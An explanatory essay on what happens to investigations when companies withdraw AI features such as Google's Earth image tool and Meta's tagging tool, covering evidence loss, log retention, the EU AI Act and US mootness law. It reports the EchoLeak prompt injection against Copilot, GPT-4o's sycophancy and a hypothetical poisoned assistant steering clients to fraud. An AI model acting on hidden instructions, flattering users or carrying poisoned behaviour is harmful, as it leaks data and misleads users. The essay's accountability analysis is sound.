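# Finishing AI investigations after a company voluntarily withdraws the product

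## What a withdrawal is and how an investigation can end

Companies sometimes take their AI products off the market, or cut them back, soon after a regulator, a court or a journalist starts asking about them. A withdrawal is a company's own decision to remove, suspend, restrict or geoblock (switch off for users in particular countries) a product or feature without a binding order to do so. The withdrawal may well stop the harm, but it also removes the most urgent reason to keep investigating. If the investigation stops too, the public never gets a finding, which is a conclusion of fact or law that an investigating body reaches itself and publishes. Allegations and a company's statements about its own product are not findings.

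### Two features that lasted a few days

On 30 July 2026 Google added an image generator, Nano Banana 2, to the web version of Google Earth, its satellite map of the world. In the launch post, *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth* (2026), product manager Horowitz invited users everywhere to zoom in on a place and type whatever they wanted to see there, but didn't mention safeguards. Researchers who rely on Google Earth to check pictures of wars and disasters tried the tool at once. NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) lists what one of them, Henk van Ess, requested: an Iranian nuclear plant, a bomb crater at a Gaza hospital, refugees on Mexico's border and a crash in Amsterdam. "Nothing was refused," he wrote. NPR's reporters easily generated images of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and a flooded US Capitol.

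Google at first defended the tool, saying that it prevented image creation on harmful topics. According to The National (2026), it was still defending the feature hours before it announced the pause on 31 July. Google said it paused the feature because people were sharing screenshots of images that appeared to violate its policies, and that it would work on stronger guardrails. It gave no detail about the violations or what the new guardrails would block (Android Authority, 2026, *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation*).

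Outsiders found the failure mode, meaning a specific, repeatable way in which a system goes wrong, on their own within hours. The tool would draw a fake catastrophe onto a real place if someone asked for one. Outsiders can only guess at the root cause, meaning the design, training, testing or management decision without which the failure would not have happened. Perhaps Google had blocks in its Gemini chatbot and nobody connected them to Google Earth. Perhaps the blocks were in place but looked for gore and nudity, so a flooded Capitol got through. Or perhaps someone at Google tried exactly these prompts before launch and judged that a watermark was enough protection. Each of these would need a different repair. On launch day, Evan Hill, a visual forensics investigator at the Washington Post, wondered whether and how Google had red-teamed the idea, that is, had people attack it before release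 to find its weak points. NPR reported his question but no answer.

Accounts differ even on whether the images had a visible watermark. According to Google's help page, *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*, every image carried both a visible and an invisible one. A week after the withdrawal, *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout* (Hong, 2026) reported in Fortune that Google had used only digital watermarks, which people cannot see. An investigator with a few saved images and access to the code could settle this in an afternoon, but it remains unresolved. Google's release notes for Google Earth, which run to 30 November 2026, have no entry for the tool's launch, removal or return, and the only item for 30 July is about a map layer for surface water.

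Meta's case from earlier that month was different. On 7 July it launched Muse Image, an image model, along with a tool that let people tag a public Instagram account and put its owner into a generated picture. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), account holders who objected had to opt out, and Meta did not notify them when somebody used their likeness. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members to opt out, and the talent agency CAA demanded that Meta get consent in advance. Meta dropped the tool on 10 July. (Stan (2026) writes in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* that it lasted a week, but by Meta's own timestamps it lasted three days and a few hours.) The only reason Meta gave in its update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) was that the feature "missed the mark".

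Outsiders could see the decision that caused the trouble here, because the opt-out default was part of the product. The worry was about what Meta did with people's public posts. The technology was not particularly novel, as CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026) observes. Outsiders still don't know whether anyone inside Meta had objected to the default and, if so, who overruled them. Meta edited its launch announcement to reflect the change, so investigators now have to get its original description of the tool from reprints such as Marketing Edge's.

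Each company's explanation ran to four sentences. Neither amounts to a post-mortem, a company's own published account of what went wrong.

### How much a withdrawal changes

Some withdrawals restrict who can use a system without changing the system itself. A paywall limits access to people who pay, and a geoblock limits it by country. MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026) reports that in January 2026 X appeared to have scaled back the image tools of its chatbot Grok for people who did not pay, while paying users kept them. A company can lift either kind of restriction by changing a setting, and until then people who still have access are using a system with the same fault.

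A filter or patch goes further, since it changes what the system does. A filter blocks certain requests or outputs, while a patch alters the software or the model. Both are about as easy to undo as a geoblock but harder to monitor from outside. Users in a blocked country will notice when a feature comes back, but few people would notice if a company loosened a filter by a few percent.

In a suspension, a company removes the whole feature but intends to bring it back. Google's pause of the Google Earth tool is an example. Google also paused Gemini's images of people in 2024 after historically inaccurate results and has since rebuilt the safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Google pulls its Earth AI image tool one day after launch*. A company can also suspend something less visible than a feature, such as a plan to train a model. In 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC),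 which supervises it under EU privacy law, that it planned to train its language models on Europeans' public posts. Meta paused after the DPC raised problems and returned with updated plans in 2025, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training* (2025). The DPC then asked Meta for a report on how well the safeguards worked.

A company that fully removes a feature often keeps the underlying technology, so it can rebuild the feature whenever it likes. Meta removed the tagging tool and, in the same announcement, kept its plans to bring Muse Image to Facebook, Messenger and advertisers. When Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's model Gemma had invented a rape accusation against her, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but kept it available to developers through a programming interface, according to Outlook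 Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio*.

Retiring a model changes the most, because every product built on that model changes too. The company can still reverse the retirement as long as it keeps the weights, the numbers that training produced. Deleting the weights is the only step here that the company cannot simply undo.

Whether a withdrawal can be reversed also matters legally. Under the mootness rule, a US federal court must dismiss a case once it can no longer give effective relief. But under the voluntary cessation exception, a defendant who has stopped the conduct must show that it can't reasonably be expected to recur to have the case dismissed. A company that has put its product behind a paywall should find that harder to show than one that has scrapped the model.

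### The stages of an investigation

Regulators do much of their work before opening an investigation. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can send warning letters, ask for information or simply talk to a company, and often doesn't need to go further, according to GRC Report's *Ofcom Sets Out Enforcement Approach as UK Online Safety Regime Takes Hold*. This sort of contact produces no findings, but the DPC (2025) credits two years of it with getting a number of AI companies to add safeguards before they launched in the EU.

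If an allegation seems to have merit after an initial assessment, the regulator opens a formal investigation. Bristows' *Enforcement under the Online Safety Act* sets out this sequence for Britain, and the European Commission follows a similar one under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The regulator then issues compulsory requests for information. In Britain, anyone who receives an information notice must comply with it, under Ofcom's enforcement guidance. The Commission also issues data retention orders, as Virkkunen told the European Parliament on its behalf (*Parliamentary question*, 2025). These powers matter a great deal for AI because only the company normally holds the records that would reveal a root cause, such as test results, internal warnings and the wording of a filter.

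The analysis that follows is private. Virkkunen told the parliamentarians that the Commission could not comment on the findings of ongoing investigations. The public usually first sees the regulator's reasoning in its provisional findings, which the Commission calls preliminary findings and Ofcom calls a provisional notice of contravention. Under section 130 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom may issue this notice when it has reasonable grounds to believe that a provider "has failed, or is failing" to meet a duty. The company then replies. When TikTok faced preliminary findings about addictive design in 2026, it got the right to review the Commission's file and respond in writing, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains, while the Commission consulted a board of national regulators. The regulator issues and publishes its decision only after these steps, and under the DSA the decision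 can include a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

This process is slow. Early in its enforcement, the Commission sent dozens of requests for information to 23 of the 25 services it then supervised, and opened nine formal investigations (Knoke, Riede and colleagues, *DSA decoded #1*). It issued its first preliminary findings, against X, in July 2024. Its first decision that a company had broken the law came on 5 December 2025, when it fined X €120 million (eucrim, *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*). By June 2026 it had issued 13 preliminary findings (Newman and Brandstätter 2026, *Big Tech companies to face steady stream of EU digital-law actions*).

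Google's tool lasted one day and Meta's three, compared with those seventeen months. Both were withdrawn before a regulator could have finished even the early stages of an investigation, and Meta paused its European training plans while the Irish regulator was still raising issues. These are only a few cases, but the timing makes sense because a company loses least by withdrawing before it has had to hand anything over. A regulator that loses interest at that point will have received few answers to its questions, so it would have little to publish even if it wanted to.

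### Five endings

An investigation that has opened can end in five ways, and they differ greatly in what a stranger could later read about the case.

| Ending | What it leaves on the public record |
|---|---|
| Findings | The investigating body's own account of what happened and whether it was unlawful |
| Consent decree or consent order | The allegations and the terms of the settlement, usually without an admission |
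| Commitments | The regulator's concerns and the company's promises |
| Closure without findings | A notice that the case is over, perhaps with a line about what the company changed |
| Silent lapse | The announcement of the opening, if there was one |

A consent decree is a settlement that a court approves and can enforce, whereas a consent order is a binding order that an agency issues itself. Commitments are promises by a company that a regulator accepts, and may make binding, instead of deciding whether the company broke the law. They can legally oblige a company to withdraw a product. For example, the Commission accepted a binding commitment from TikTok to withdraw its TikTok Lite Rewards programme, as Knoke and colleagues note. In a closure without findings, the regulator ends all or part of an investigation without concluding whether the company broke the law. In a silent lapse, the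 case stops moving and nobody announces that it has ended.

Parts of a single investigation can end in different ways. The Commission closed the advertising transparency part of its TikTok investigation with binding commitments in December 2025, while the parts on researchers' access to data and on addictive design went to preliminary findings. On a single day, it accepted commitments from AliExpress on advertising and recommendations and issued a preliminary finding of breach on illegal products, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*.

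Whether an investigation ends in a finding or a promise from the company may depend on how the company responds. National Law Review's *Cooperation, Commitments and the Digital Services Act. A Tale of Two Platforms* (2025) compares two platforms accused of similar conduct and attributes their different outcomes less to the substance of the infringements than to each company's response. Two cases are thin evidence for a general rule, but if it holds, the public may learn little about a serious fault when the company cooperates.

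An investigation can end with as little as a press statement. When Meta decided to ask British users for consent to targeted advertising, a question of privacy and not of AI, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, welcomed the change in a short statement. The statement repeated the ICO's view that Meta's earlier terms were not in line with UK law (ICO, 2025). That is more than many closures offer, but much less than a reasoned decision with evidence that others can check. Findings can also lead to a fix that is supervised from outside the company. In July 2026, seven months after fining X, the Commission accepted the company's plan to fix its advertising archive and its data access for researchers, according to Tech Policy Press.

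### Four purposes, and the one that a withdrawal serves

People want investigations for at least four reasons: to stop a harm, to compensate those who suffered it, to deter other companies, and to learn what went wrong. A withdrawal stops the harm faster than any regulator could. Google, for example, took its tool offline in a day.

Even so, a withdrawal stops only new harm. Images that people have already made stay in circulation. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a database of AI incidents with machine-written summaries. Its *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that withdrawing consent did not remove pictures the tool had already generated. Some of the damage may also not depend on the tool being available. Van Ess says in Hong's article that an official who wants to dismiss a genuine photograph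 of an atrocity can do so without the tool, as long as the public knows it exists. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) quotes a stronger version of this point from an anonymous X account with nearly two million followers, which wrote of "catastrophic damage" to the credibility of satellite imagery. That is surely too strong for one feature that was available for one day.

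Victims can't be compensated until someone knows who they are. Meta did not tell people when someone used their likeness, so a person whose face appears in a humiliating picture may not know it exists. If Meta kept logs, the people affected could be identified from them. Taking the tool down neither notifies nor compensates these people, and most of them would probably never find out unless someone outside Meta demanded the logs.

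A company that launches a feature worldwide, waits for the reaction and withdraws it within days suffers some embarrassment and wastes engineering work. These consequences matter for deterrence, and regulators should welcome quick withdrawals. But The Next Web places the Google Earth episode in a series of fast launches and withdrawals by Google, which suggests that the embarrassment of 2024 did not make the company much more cautious in 2026.

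Leaving an investigation unfinished does the most harm to what others can learn from it. Anyone about to put an image generator into a map, a news archive or a medical atlas would want to know whether Google's blocks failed or were never there. The Next Web describes the guardrails as missing at launch, Google maintains that it prevented images on harmful topics, and OECD's *Google Withdraws AI Image Generator from Google Earth After Misinformation Concerns* (2026) describes the misuse without giving a technical cause. Less is lost with Meta's tool, because any competitor can learn from its opt-out default. Finding out what went wrong with Google's tool requires test records and filter settings that only Google has.

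## What evidence disappears when an AI system is changed or switched off

An investigator who wanted to know why Google's map tool showed the US Capitol flooded would first try to reproduce the result. Repeating the prompt would not be enough, because the output also depends on the model version, the system prompt (the company's standing instructions, placed before the user's input), the filters and classifiers that screen requests and results, the sampling settings that control how random each answer is, and any documents or web pages the system looks up. To learn why nobody caught the fault before launch, the investigator would also need the company's tests and risk assessments.

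### What it takes to reproduce one failure

Two papers list this evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) covers systems that act on a user's behalf, for example by sending email or buying things. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) covers AI systems in general. The main items on these lists differ greatly in how well they survive when a company changes or switches off a system.

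| Evidence | Who normally holds it | What a patch or shutdown does |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public | A new version takes over under the same product name, and the old one survives only in the developer's archive |
| System prompt | The company that runs the product | An edit replaces the text, and the old wording survives only in a change log |
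| Filters and classifiers | The company that runs the product | A patch often starts here, so the version that let the failure through is the first to go |
| Sampling settings | The company, though customers with direct access can often set some themselves | The settings for a particular request vanish unless a log recorded them |
| Retrieval sources | The company, or the owners of outside websites | They keep changing even without a patch |
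| Logs | The company, and sometimes its business customers | A shutdown stops new entries while routine deletion eats into the old ones |
| Pre-release tests and risk assessments | The developer | Neither a patch nor a shutdown touches them, but outsiders never had them, and the staff who can explain them move on |

Sometimes a change to the system prompt is the whole explanation for a chatbot's behavior. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed a system prompt change that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. A company can reverse such a change in seconds, and afterwards outsiders can see the deleted instruction only if the company publishes it.

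Other failures are hard to explain even with all the evidence. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model became excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI's best guess was that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. Testing that guess would require comparing versions with different combinations of the changes, so investigators would need the change log and the intermediate versions as much as the final model.

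Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence by how fast it decays. The chips' working memory is lost first, often within a single request. The model's full input, including the system prompt and anything it looked up, is usually lost when the request ends unless the company logs it. Weights and training data can last for years and are often the best evidence of a cause, but they usually stay with the developer. A shutdown therefore has little effect on the most fragile evidence from past failures, because that evidence is already gone, but it removes the chance to reproduce it with recording switched on.

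Companies keep logs for a limited time. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have no logs kept. An investigation that starts two months after a withdrawal may find only the conversations that the company's detectors flagged, which are a poor guide to the failures the detectors missed.

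### Why outside testers lose access first

A developer examining its own model has what Dehghantanha and Homayoun call white-box access, which includes the weights and the training data. A business that builds a product on someone else's model has grey-box access, which covers logs, prompts and settings but not the model's internals. Journalists, academics and, at the outset, most regulators have black-box access, which means they can type something in and see what comes out. All of their evidence comes through the public interface, which a withdrawal closes. On 1 August, for example, Google could still have run its image generator on a satellite picture of the Capitol, but Henk van Ess, who had tested the tool on launch day, had only the images he had saved.

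Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer traces the behaviour, with high confidence, to poisoned training examples. The firm can use its logs to rule out some explanations. The regulator trains an imitation of the model and shows that the behaviour is systematic, but it can't tell whether the fault is in the model or the inputs. It then learns that the developer has already updated the model.

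Testers can get around a paywall or a geoblock by paying or working from another country. A patch is a bigger problem because the interface stays open under the same product name, so testers may go on collecting results without knowing that they come from a different system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore want "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that ties each output to the exact model, configuration and retrieved material behind it. Without one, a tester whose prompt worked on Monday and failed on Tuesday can't be sure whether the company fixed something or the output varied by chance.

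### How many clean trials it takes

Because chance plays a part in each answer, one refusal proves little. Take an invented example. A company patches an image tool and announces that it now produces a forbidden image less than once in 100,000 requests. An outside laboratory sends *n* requests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability drops to 5%:

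(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the laboratory can rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%. If the tool handles a million requests a day, it could still produce 3,000 forbidden images daily. Ruling out rates above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials, or about five weeks at one request every ten seconds, day and night. At the same pace, a tester with a single day, roughly as long as Google's tool was available, would complete 8,640 trials and, if all were clean, could rule out only rates above about 1 in 2,900.

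The laboratory also has to start again whenever the company changes the system, because combined trials of two versions don't measure either one. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the laboratory needs about 474,000 trials in total.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what real users type. People who want forbidden images look for phrasing that works and share it, so a laboratory can run 300,000 bland prompts and miss the one that everybody on a forum is using. A random sample of the company's own logs is therefore better evidence, if the logs still exist.

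A claim that violations "fell by half", of the kind X has made about Grok, doesn't show how many violations remain. Suppose two products each receive ten million requests a day. If the first goes from 2 violations per 100 requests to 1, it still produces 100,000 a day. If the second goes from 2 per million to 1, it produces ten. Both companies can truthfully announce the same improvement. If the claim is about the number of violations and not the rate, the product may not have changed at all, since a paywall that drives away half the users could halve the count by itself.

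An outsider who hears the claim after the patch can test only the new version. They can't check the starting number unless the company kept a copy of the old version or was required to keep the logs.

### Orders to keep the records

In January 2026, after Grok had produced sexual images of women and children, the European Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about the chatbot until the end of the year. The Commission had not yet opened an investigation into Grok (The Brussels Times, *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok*). The order extended an earlier one about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content (GDN Online, *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*).

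The European Commission opened its formal investigation on 26 January. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining, among other things, whether X carried out and submitted a risk assessment of Grok's functions before deploying them. Patching Grok cannot change the answer, which depends on whether X has a dated report.

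However, the order only requires X to keep what it has, not to write down what it never recorded, and it's doubtful that "documents and data" includes a working copy of the old Grok. The order also expires in less than twelve months, on 31 December 2026, unless the Commission extends it. That is short compared with the Commission's first case against X, which took two years to reach a decision, from December 2023 to December 2025.

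In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must stop destroying relevant material, even without an order. Its lawyers usually send staff an instruction to keep the material, called a litigation hold. Courts intervene when the parties disagree about how much to keep, as happened in the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI.

The publishers complained in January 2025 that OpenAI was deleting ChatGPT's output logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything, and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. On 13 May, having received no commitment from the company, Wang ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright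 Infringement Litigation*). The order included chats that OpenAI would otherwise have had to erase because of user requests or privacy laws.

District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports his reasoning that some users might delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The two sides later negotiated an end to the order. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025) explains that OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve logs ended on 26 September 2025, but that it had to keep those it had already set aside, except logs from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

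A company may not have to hand over every log it keeps. To protect users' privacy, the court cut the number of logs OpenAI had to hand over from tens of billions to 20 million and had the company remove identifying details, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Even this small fraction can show that a failure is rare. If the sample is random and contains no instance of the failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 1 in 6.7 million, with 95% confidence.

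In March 2026, Wang went further and ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected books and articles (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). Logs like these can provide the baseline figure that would otherwise be lost when a system is patched.

However, the hold came more than a year after The New York Times sued in 2023, and OpenAI's routine deletion continued in the meantime. In a motion for sanctions in July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accused the company of deleting or compressing billions of conversations, which made them unsearchable. This is one side's allegation, but the timing matters to regulators because a hold protects only what still exists when it takes effect. A hold also depends on a lawsuit, which may never be filed over a feature that lasts three days.

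### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act restricts how companies may alter evidence when they investigate a serious incident. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report any such incident, for example a death, serious damage to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Paragraph 6, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), then requires the provider to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But if an investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, the provider may not carry it out "prior to informing the competent authorities of such action".

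Read literally, the restriction applies to investigations and not to repairs, so a company might argue that it doesn't cover an emergency patch. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets it more broadly, so that the provider must notify the authority of any change that could harm the assessment. Its examples include software updates, new configurations, overwritten training data, disabled monitoring tools and modified log files. Even on this reading, the provider doesn't have to wait for permission. The notice is still useful if someone at the authority is ready to request a copy of the system the same day.

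Nobody has to comply with Article 73 yet. The Commission originally gave August 2026 as the starting date, and the chapter containing the article does apply from 2 August 2026. But the article binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the July 2026 amendments postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The reporting duty will therefore apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys, according to the Latvian central bank's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. The final guidance had also not been published by mid-2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

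Even after those dates, the Act will cover a high-risk system that was already on the market only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. An image generator in a map or a social network isn't on the high-risk list, so Article 73(6) would not have applied to Google's tool or Meta's.

A less conspicuous amendment, Article 75a, may prove more useful. It lets the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, order a company to retain all data and documents needed to check its compliance with the Act, and to give access to its AI systems and explain them. The AI Office can fine a company that disobeys. This power extends beyond high-risk systems to most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and to AI systems within the largest online platforms, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)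 describes as the AI Office's exclusive jurisdiction. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, two days after Google took its map tool down.

The same amendments made a failure's reproducibility part of a legal test. From 2 December 2026 the Act bans certain systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban also covers systems not intended for this purpose if they lack adequate safeguards and such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Once a company has patched its system, an authority will need the old version, or logs showing that the outcome occurred repeatedly, to prove that it was reproducible.

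### When the remedy is deletion

Sometimes a regulator orders the destruction of data and models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. The consent order required Everalbum to delete those photos, along with the facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. A fine alone would have left the company with a product built on data it had no right to use that way.

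Nobody can test a deleted model, so it would be impossible to measure later how often Everalbum's software misidentified people, or whether it did worse with some groups than with others. That loss was probably small, because the FTC's complaint was about what the company did with the photos, and paper records can show that. The loss would be much larger with an image generator that produces abuse material, where the open question is how the model behaves and why.

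People whose photos were used to train a model have a strong argument against keeping it for study. They wanted their data gone, and someone could leak even a sealed copy of the model or quietly put it back into use. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang faced much the same conflict over chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete, and she ordered the company to keep them in separate storage.

The FTC or a court could treat a model in a similar way. The company would stop using it at once, an outside laboratory would test a sealed copy for a fixed period, and then everyone would delete it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend recording a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short fingerprint computed from the file, to prove later that the laboratory tested the right model. The hash can be kept after the deletion, since nobody can rebuild a model from it. For some training data, such as child abuse images,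 even temporary storage may be unacceptable, and the laboratory would have to work from the weights alone.

### What investigators need from the company

Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on news reports and voluntary submissions, so they contain little of this evidence. Ezell and colleagues propose that companies supply it in two steps. Every incident report would include the exact model and system version, the non-sensitive settings, the tools the system used and a redacted log. If the incident deserved a closer look, investigators could ask for the full logs, the model's written reasoning, the test results and a change log for each version. In severe cases, they could work with the same version in the same technical environment, if necessary on the company's premises.

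Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions and get the assistant to leak confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. The public advisories describe what happened but not why the assistant followed the instructions, so Ezell and colleagues could only suggest possible explanations. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. To decide between these explanations and judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate, an investigator would need the email as Copilot processed it, the intermediate steps, and the change log of its defences before and after the patch.

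Even with access, investigators could not settle everything. A model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that led to its answer, as Ezell and colleagues concede. Dehghantanha and Homayoun have yet to try their procedure on a body of real investigations. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for analysing logs because researchers don't yet share a standard one. Without one, two teams could well calculate different failure rates from the same 20 million conversations.

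## When a US court may go on after the defendant stops

OpenAI's logs survived because publishers had sued the company and a judge could order it to keep them. Outsiders can get such an order only while a lawsuit lasts, and a defendant that has withdrawn the product will often ask the court to dismiss the case as moot.

### Who has to prove what

The mootness rule comes from Article III of the US Constitution, which lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies". Chief Justice Roberts explained in *Already, LLC v. Nike, Inc.* (2013) that a case can be moot no matter how strongly the parties still disagree about whether the conduct was lawful. A federal judge therefore can't keep a case open just to find out why an AI system failed.

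Someone who sues a company over an AI feature and asks for an injunction, a court order to stop, must first prove that she has standing. This means that the company has caused or is about to cause her a concrete injury that a ruling would probably remedy. If the company then switches the feature off and argues that the case is moot, the voluntary cessation exception shifts the burden to the company, which must prove that the conduct can't reasonably be expected to recur. The Supreme Court calls this burden "formidable". Without this exception, a defendant could stop, win a dismissal, start again and do the same whenever somebody sued.

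If the company's evidence covers everything the plaintiff complained about, she has to answer with evidence of her own. If the case survives, she must still persuade the judge that she needs an injunction.

The burden shifts to the company only if the plaintiff sues before the company stops. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw Environmental Services* (as edited by Gillman, Graber and Whittington), Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg explains the difference with a case about police chokeholds in Los Angeles. A man the police had once choked could not sue for an injunction because he couldn't show that it was likely to happen to him again. But if he had had a valid claim, a temporary ban on chokeholds would not have made it moot. A risk that is too speculative to start a case can therefore still be enough to keep one going.

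The timing of a suit matters a great deal for features as short-lived as Google's map tool and Meta's tagging tool. Anyone who asked for an injunction a week after the launch would have had to prove that the feature was likely to come back. If they had sued on launch day, the company would have had to prove that it was unlikely to.

### From company boards to running shoes

The modern test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. W. T. Grant Co.* (1953). The government had brought an antitrust suit against three pairs of competing corporations and a man who sat on all their boards. He resigned one seat in each pair and swore that he didn't intend to return. The justices held that his resignations had not made the case moot, but they upheld the trial judge's refusal to grant an injunction. To get one, the government had to show a "cognizable danger of recurrent violation",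 something more than a mere possibility, according to the text of the opinion on FindLaw.

In *City of Mesquite v. Aladdin's Castle, Inc.* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Texas city's requirement that its police chief check whether people who wanted to open an arcade had "connections with criminal elements". Aladdin's Castle, an arcade company, argued that the phrase was unconstitutionally vague, and the city deleted it during the appeal. The justices decided the question anyway, because nothing prevented the city from restoring the phrase and the city had announced that it would. The city had also relaxed an age limit for Aladdin's customers and later reimposed it. Aladdin lost on the vagueness point because the justices saw nothing unconstitutional in giving a police chief vague instructions about what to investigate.

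By the same reasoning, a habit of pausing features and bringing them back would count against a company. In 2024, for example, Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people and later brought it back, though Google could argue that a relaunch with better safeguards isn't the same conduct.

A late withdrawal can undo a ruling. When a case becomes moot during an appeal, the higher court normally vacates the lower court's judgment, as the Supreme Court noted in *Mesquite*. A losing party that makes the case moot by settling usually doesn't get the judgment vacated.

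In *Laidlaw* (2000) the defendant ran a hazardous-waste incinerator in South Carolina and often discharged more pollution into a river than its permit allowed. When the environmental group Friends of the Earth gave notice that it would sue, Laidlaw asked the state to sue first and settled that suit within the 60-day notice period. The group sued anyway. Laidlaw was largely complying with its permit by August 1992, and it later closed the plant. Ginsburg wrote for a 7–2 majority that a case becomes moot only if it is "absolutely clear" that the conduct can't reasonably be expected to recur. The closure didn't necessarily make the case moot, because Laidlaw had apparently kept its permit, and the Court left that question to the lower courts.

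Ginsburg argued on practical grounds that the parties have often litigated for years by the time mootness comes up, so abandoning the case "may prove more wasteful than frugal". Justice Antonin Scalia disagreed, arguing that a plaintiff needs essentially the same live dispute to continue a case as to begin one. The trial in *Laidlaw* gives some support to Ginsburg's point. The judge imposed a penalty of $405,800 for the violations but concluded that they had caused no demonstrated harm to the environment. If the case had ended when the discharges did, Laidlaw could have claimed this but would have had no court finding to support it.

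The Nike case then showed how a defendant can meet the test. Nike had accused a small rival, Already, of copying its Air Force 1 shoe, and Already counterclaimed that Nike's trademark was invalid. Nike dropped its claims and gave Already a binding covenant, in which it promised "unconditionally and irrevocably" to make no trademark claim or demand against Already, its distributors or its customers over any existing design or future imitation of one. Roberts couldn't imagine a shoe that would infringe the trademark but fall outside this promise.

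Already then had to show concrete plans for such a shoe, and it had none. The case was moot, so the courts never decided whether Nike's trademark was valid. Already protested that big companies could now threaten small ones with doubtful trademarks and promise not to sue the few that fought back. Roberts answered that a policy objection doesn't create a live dispute. A defendant can therefore avoid a ruling, without admitting or explaining anything, if it gives up enough in a form that a court can enforce.

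### "Currently available information"

The US government tried to get the same result with a much weaker promise. According to Justia's summary of *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), Yonas Fikre, a US citizen from Portland, Oregon, travelled to Sudan on business in 2009. He alleges that two FBI agents told him the government had put him on the No Fly List, which bars people from flights to, from and within the United States. They questioned him about his mosque and offered to help get him off the list if he informed on other members. He refused. He then went to the United Arab Emirates, where, he says, the authorities detained him for 106 days at the FBI's request.

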